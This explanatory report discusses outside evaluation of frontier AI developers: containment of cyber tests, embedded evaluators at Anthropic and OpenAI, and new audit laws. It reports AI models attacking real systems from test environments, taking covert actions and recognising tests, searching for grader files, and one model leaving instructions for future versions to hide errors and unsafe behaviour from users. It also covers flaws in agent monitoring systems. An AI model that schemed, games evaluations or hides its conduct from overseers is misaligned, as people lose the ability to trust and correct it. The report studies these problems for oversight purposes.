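Hurel and colleagues deal mainly with people who misuse access or make mistakes, and leave aside harm that begins with the model's own misbehaviour, the main problem in the summer of 2026. Some of that misbehaviour occurred in outsiders' tests. UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, and models reached real systems from test environments run by the cybersecurity contractor Irregular. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

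Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer, and in August OpenAI tightened its rules for outside testers. A short halt can be reasonable for cyber tests. Evaluators often run them with the model's filters off, so the test environment may be the main protection for everyone outside it. If nobody knows whether the environment will contain the model, each new run puts those people at risk.

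That reason applies only to tests in which a model can act on a network. It does not justify stopping a biologist from questioning a model or an investigator from reading transcripts. It also applies to tests by the developer's own staff. The Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation that OpenAI was running on its own infrastructure, so excluding outside testers would not have prevented it. If a company stops outside cyber tests but continues similar ones itself, it needs to show that its containment is better than the outside testers'.

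The remedies OpenAI announced for its research systems would mostly work for outside tests too. They include better-isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring of the models' reasoning. A developer could require the same protections from an evaluator and inspect them before a test begins. This would be a better response to the incidents than reducing what evaluators can see, especially since METR needed the agents' raw reasoning to work out why they had attacked. The companies later pledged to host embedded evaluators, which suggests they did not consider deep access too dangerous in itself.

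Safer access could still exclude small evaluators. Few university groups or small nonprofits could spend months on a secure test network, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. A developer could lend these groups its own secure environment, but it could then watch their tests.

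## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are supposed to arrive earlier and stay longer than the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who came after the damage was done and had six days on site. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. The arrangements the two companies announced over the next two months differed a good deal from each other, and OpenAI's also differed from what its chief executive had promised.

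### The argument for working inside

Apollo Research had been asking for more than ordinary pre-release access since at least the spring. Much of its argument is about evaluation awareness, which can make a model's behaviour in tests misleading.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tried to train scheming out of OpenAI's o3. They taught it to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting, and measured how often it took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. The rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). But OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise tests might have confounded the results.

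The researchers also edited o3's reasoning directly. When they removed the passages in which it considered whether it was in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent (Apollo Research with AVERI, *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, 2026). The two experiments had different baselines, so their rates shouldn't be compared with each other, but in both o3 took covert actions more often when it was not thinking about a test. Nobody could have run these experiments through the public API, because customers can't edit a closed model's reasoning partway through an answer.

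Models seem to be recognizing more often that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports awareness rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models. These rates come from different kinds of model, so they don't measure a steady trend. Some models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

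Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to catch evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5 percent of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8 percent of the time. With another method, which turns activations into written explanations, Anthropic found signs of it 16 percent of the time in cases where the model never mentioned a test. Both methods infer what a model represents internally, so these rates are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, an evaluator who sees only the written reasoning would miss most cases.

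Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, the model's activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to fine-tune the model. Some developers can also use a technique called steering to suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same tools as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need them.

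Evaluators could use most of these tools without working on site. A developer could provide them over a secure connection, and Apollo itself suggests isolated test environments. The evidence on evaluation awareness therefore supports deep access more than it supports embedding. On-site evaluators can also use evidence from outside tests, such as records of what models did while engineers used them for ordinary work. Such work gives a model fewer signs of a test, though the model may still treat it as one.

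Those records also cover models that never reach customers, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. They still matter when a company cancels a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company may keep using the model internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered internal models by assessing whole companies instead of individual releases.

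The evidence on company procedures comes from people who have worked inside the companies. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A tester with access only to the model could not have found these flaws, because they were in the software around it.

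Apollo Research also wants outsiders to review training runs. A developer that wants to show its training did not reward scheming, without revealing how it trains its models, could let an outsider read the sensitive records and publish only the conclusion. Apollo accepts that developers know their own training far better than outsiders can, but thinks that detecting scheming takes different skills, which one group could develop and use at several companies. It says this would work only if such reviews became normal across the industry. Apollo would benefit from that, since it does this work. Readers would also have to place a lot of trust in the reviewer, because they could not check the evidence themselves.

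### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that the company would let outside evaluators such as METR verify that it was following its safety commitments and assess how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. He made the pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

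Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that embedded evaluators would have "access comparable to an employee's". They would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, speak directly to staff, and report incidents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on the same day as Amodei. His phrase was "employee-like access".

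Neither phrase is very precise, because employees of the same company can have very different access. For example, a researcher who trains models can open the training code, but a sales manager can't. Anthropic also admitted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment that depends on its findings.

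### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the day of the letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Together, that would be about $400 million a year, roughly five times the UK AI Security Institute's budget, based on the Associated Press's figures. However, "capacity" may include much besides testing Anthropic's models.

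Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It said it does so because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture also earns money from Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with an Accenture practice built around Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture therefore seems to fail the letter's condition on other commercial business. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture would have to explain to clients why it was selling them services based on Claude.

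Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. That knowledge could well improve tests of the product. Accenture's incentives are a little more mixed than they first appear. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A reputation for going easy on Anthropic might hurt Accenture with the public, but it might not hurt it much with other developers, who would be choosing their own evaluator.

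### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR came closer to the September pledge. On 15 October the company said that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The comparison clarified which employees Anthropic had in mind. METR planned to use its own money. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic was encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

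Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

These terms came out of a disagreement over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Another person said that the two sides in such talks often disagree because the same information can be both intellectual property and evidence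 about risk.

Anthropic has a strong reason to protect its models' architecture, for example, because a leaked design could help a competitor a great deal. But a change in design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and METR relied heavily on written reasoning in its spring risk report. METR would probably see the effects in the transcripts, though perhaps later than someone who had seen the design.

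Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work. But METR was there because Anthropic had invited it, whereas bank inspectors work for a public authority, and a bank can't end an inspection if it dislikes the findings.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the concern about money, but people can also find it hard to criticise former colleagues and friends, and six people working in Anthropic's offices will probably make more friends there.

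METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three levels that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is on the first level. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face. In mid-October it said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. That includes the partnership with Accenture, which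 therefore did not yet have the employee-like access Anthropic had described when introducing it in September.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Worries about models that reason less visibly were also part of a dispute at OpenAI. In about early October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Before joining OpenAI, he and Balesni had led a well-known paper on the value of monitoring models' chains of thought.

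OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). On 9 October its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They did not specify the breach in the statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces.

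The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally, and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason for his dismissal was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

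A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives more background. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting confused. The company then began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

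Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, as the suspected source and asked to see chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and METR has since hired him. Balesni said he had sent Greenblatt a proposal for preserving readable reasoning, but that he had OpenAI's permission to speak to him and had removed company secrets first. He and Korbak said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. OpenAI said Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason.

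Wang's account differs from the other two. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

It isn't clear from the public record who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen the evidence either. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule and also be unwelcome for other reasons.

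Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation harder, because evaluators learn a lot from staff who mention problems nobody thought to write down. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts.

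### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company said the work would also support its commitments under the White House accord. Assessors would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed.

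The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on press accounts, mainly ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

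| Assessor | Question | Duration | Models and records | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and rewards; monitoring records | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, subject to redaction |
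| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? A second assessment would test its monitoring | Not given | Samples of the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Not given | Terms not given |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | Not given | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | Terms not given |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

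Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, has a different role from the other evaluators. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training runs and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it. He also relays a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is unlikely to show readers whether OpenAI is meeting its commitments.

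Transluce's project is narrower. It reviews tests that OpenAI already runs after the later stages of training and looks for gaps in them. The review is useful because OpenAI itself relies on those tests, but Transluce can work only with the models, documents and people that OpenAI has approved.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which makes its agreement the easiest to criticise as well as the easiest to assess. Six of its staff are to examine four claims:

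- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

An outside tester with good remote access could investigate the claim about tests and red-teaming. Checking the claims about training and internal use requires records that only the developer has. Both claims are that something did not happen, which is hard to establish from a sample. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of internal use and found no attempt at subversion, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. But if OpenAI's agents had run a million sessions, there could still have been as many as 1,000 attempts. Apollo would have to search the remaining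 sessions with automated monitors, so its answer on internal use will depend partly on its answer about detection.

The choice of model also matters. OpenAI has already reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If that counts as subversion, there may be evidence against at least one of the claims for Sol before Apollo begins. The agreement limits access to specific models and periods, so a favourable report on one model would provide little evidence about the others.

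OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information may be unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from publications, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

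Evidence of a serious problem will often be both confidential and unfavourable. If Apollo found that a reward had taught a model to hide its actions, the details of that reward would probably be a trade secret, and OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove them without breaking the rule. Readers would learn Apollo's conclusion and know that evidence was missing. That is still much better than the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, which required testers to get written approval before publishing.

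Apollo's terms are also better than those of the summer pilot by METR and Redwood. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose the redactions. Their researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future.

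The strictest rules in Apollo's agreement concern contact with OpenAI's employees. OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

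If an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can check the monitoring records and report any gap it finds. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no records to check and would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. Requiring records or an attestation reasonably protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact. An engineer not on the list would have to accept, before saying anything of substance, that OpenAI would hear of the approach, and after the October dismissals many might decide to keep quiet.

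An approved list has the advantage that staff on it know they are allowed to talk, which is part of what Korbak had asked for. OpenAI could keep that advantage by letting any employee speak to assessors privately about safety, except on a short list of forbidden subjects. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to this.

### METR's scope and its own proposal

On 14 October, a month before OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed how developers should let outsiders assess them. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, METR's alignment assessment proposal is meant to help people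 understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the proposal. It covers one reinforcement learning run, though that run is the largest OpenAI has carried out. METR would set its own priorities and could change its searches and experiments as it learned more, but only within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which OpenAI did not define.

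One large run is a sensible place to start, since OpenAI linked the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to a training run. METR would also get transcripts from during training, before any final checkpoint exists. But the assessment can't show what happened in other runs or in the company's everyday use of its agents. If METR can sample transcripts at random from the whole run, it can estimate how common a behaviour was. If OpenAI selects the transcripts, as it did with the first ones in the Hugging Face inquiry, METR can only report what those transcripts contain.

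OpenAI's wording was also tentative, saying that it "intended" to conduct the two assessments and had "preliminarily agreed" to the one on monitoring. METR's part was therefore less settled than the announcement of four signed agreements might suggest.

### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company matters only with approved colleagues (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

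Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticised the company's control over the assessments. It reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a research team and the staff they can speak to. It also objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Different terms can be justified, since a group studying activations needs different access from one interviewing engineers, but they make it harder for an assessor to insist on a condition that another has given up.

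Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there were no standards for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally.

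This answers some of the criticism of the scopes, but not the comparison with Altman's promise. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR access similar to that of its risk teams despite the lack of standards. An employee can normally read Slack, and can speak to a colleague without asking permission. There may be good reasons to keep outsiders off Slack, where they could come across trade secrets, customer data and personal remarks unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet the September pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

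Most of the results were still to come. Apollo did not say when its four-month pilot would start, but even if it began on the day of the announcement, it would run until mid-March 2027.

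## Laws that require outside testing

Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their embedded evaluators such different terms because no law set any. How much control over testing a law takes from developers depends on who must accept testing, who picks the evaluator, who pays, what access the developer must give, who sees the result, and what the penalty is for refusing. By December 2026 the European Commission had the power to demand access to a model, and Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2028. California had passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. A bill in Congress would require more than any of these state laws.

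### The European Commission's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient, or when the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The article does not provide for routine tests. Before asking for access, the office may question the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

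The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the developer must then provide. The Commission can ask for API access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also set minimum connection speeds, so a developer could not comply by offering the shared, capped access that private testers have complained about. The Commission could probably work out the model's architecture from the code and weights, while even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes those details.

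The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the examiners do. This protects the examiners, whereas Bucknall and colleagues had pointed out that most remedies for the privacy problem in outside testing protect only the developer. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the Commission still needs a way to check that the logging is off.

The Commission can appoint independent experts as examiners, and a developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. An automatic ban might exclude many of the groups with relevant experience, since they gained it by working with developers. The Commission presumably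 pays the experts, since it can hire them through its ordinary procurement procedures and the regulation does not charge developers for their work.

The results go to the Commission. The regulation's chapter on evaluations doesn't require it to publish them, and the experts must keep sensitive information confidential. The public might therefore learn of a bad result only if the Commission acted on it.

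Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings and could keep the model off the European market. That threat probably works less well for a model that an American company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

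### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to doing their own testing.

Under the Code, the developer chooses the evaluators. It must give them adequate time, information, computing power and access to the model, which for some tests can include its activations and gradients or a version with few safeguards. The Code's guideline for most evaluations is 20 business days, but evaluators have no obvious way to enforce it.

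A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer looked for evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so a developer that sets strict security conditions and offers little time could search in good faith and still find nobody.

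Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. The access covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought of both. Signatories agree not to train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues had asked for much of this in their safe-harbour proposal. A university group with this access could avoid the refusals that spoil many tests through the public API. But the developer still chooses which groups to admit, although it must publish its criteria.

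A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. It would then have to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. It covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

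The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own frontier AI framework, the published document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. "Audits of AI models" is therefore a slightly misleading description. If the developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether they did. If it promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate, the auditor has much less to check. This gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks, and a developer could pass the audit without any outsider having tested its model.

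The developer hires the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. This publication requirement is still a change from most of the private contracts, under which an evaluator might need the developer's approval to publish anything.

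New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no such audit. Latham & Watkins write that the Illinois requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also treats it as a difference between Illinois's law and New York's amended act. The three states' laws are otherwise very similar, and all require large developers to publish a framework.

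### California's laws about auditors

California's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

The first law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for the status and lose it. Applicants must show technical expertise, explain their methods and manage their conflicts of interest. The company under assessment can pay them at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

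SB 813 gives these organisations no right of access to anything. Some may be able to test frontier models before release, but only if a developer invites them. A news article on the senator's website, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes the organisations as able to do such testing.

The bill originally offered developers much more legal protection. In April 2025, it would have given them civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit that meets one of the standards identified under it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit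 over harm. This retreat seems sensible, because protection in court would have given developers a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier.

AB 1405 is stricter, but it applies to auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules. Auditors may not:

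- audit a company if they have a financial or business relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- audit their own work, such as a control they helped to design
- negotiate for a job with the company during the audit
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.

Several existing arrangements would face restrictions under these rules if they counted as covered audits. Accenture earns money from services built on Claude, so it would have to show that this did not impair its judgement of Anthropic. Goodfire probably could not audit any monitoring it had helped OpenAI build. Most capability tests, and a university group's tests through the public API, would not count as covered audits because their purpose is not to check compliance with state law.

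The legislature weakened the rule against auditors taking a job with the company they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bans it only during the audit. State-licensed accountants and accounting firms can follow their own professional rules instead of these, provided their reports cover the same subjects.

The auditor has to report any material gaps in the access and evidence it received. But the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

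### Why Anthropic and OpenAI backed the California bills

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported these bills. The texts suggest several reasons, the simplest being that the bills put little burden on developers. SB 813 requires nothing of them, and AB 1405 puts the fees, the record-keeping and the risk of removal from the register on auditors. A developer could support both bills and still decide for itself whether to let anyone test its models.

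The laws could also help developers directly. A developer that chooses to be audited can use the audit as evidence in a lawsuit. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in the criteria for their assessors. This may be reasonable, since few others know the systems as well, but it lets the companies influence how demanding the criteria are.

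Illinois may be another reason, because developers will need qualified auditors there from 2028 and a recognised pool in California would make them easier to find. Large AI companies also prefer states to have similar rules. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged lawmakers to pass matching state laws as a "de facto" national standard.

The companies' stated concern about safety may still be sincere. A careful developer gains if customers can tell its models from a careless rival's, and both companies had started to admit outside evaluators before any state required it. But their support for laws that require so little of them is weak evidence of whether they are sincere. The software industry was divided on the subject. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) opposed an earlier version of the auditor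 register.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill now before Congress would make outside verification compulsory for the largest developers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. Its text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers according to their computing power, revenue and spending on AI development, with the money counted over the previous 36 months:

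| Tier | Who belongs to it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but must publish how far third parties took part in its assessments |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The yearly audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

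The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois and has the same weakness, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework. The licensed verifier would have the much harder job of deciding whether the framework, and everything the company does to detect and reduce risk, is good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" as a comparison. The model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of both. For one kind of benefit and one kind of disaster, the test is roughly:

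*p*(benefit) × size of benefit > *p*(catastrophe) × size of catastrophe

This definition is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, which is an average of 10 deaths. The developer replies that the model will probably speed up medical research and save thousands of lives. The verifier would have to judge both claims, and the developer will usually have more evidence about the benefits than anybody has about the disaster. A very useful model could also pass despite a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

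The bill's rules on access are more convincing. A very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit in its report. OpenAI's list of employees whom Apollo Research may speak to would be hard to justify under these rules. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing a dangerous model.

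Verifiers would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer would have no chance to ask for changes before the government saw the findings. For the yearly audit, the auditor would report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text.

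A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use provisionally for up to 45 days, or for up to 90 days with a full written finding. American evaluators have no formal referral process like this today.

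The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing and verification, and its sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one of its targets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that in June, when a forerunner of the bill was circulating, the Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter". In September the bill was still awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

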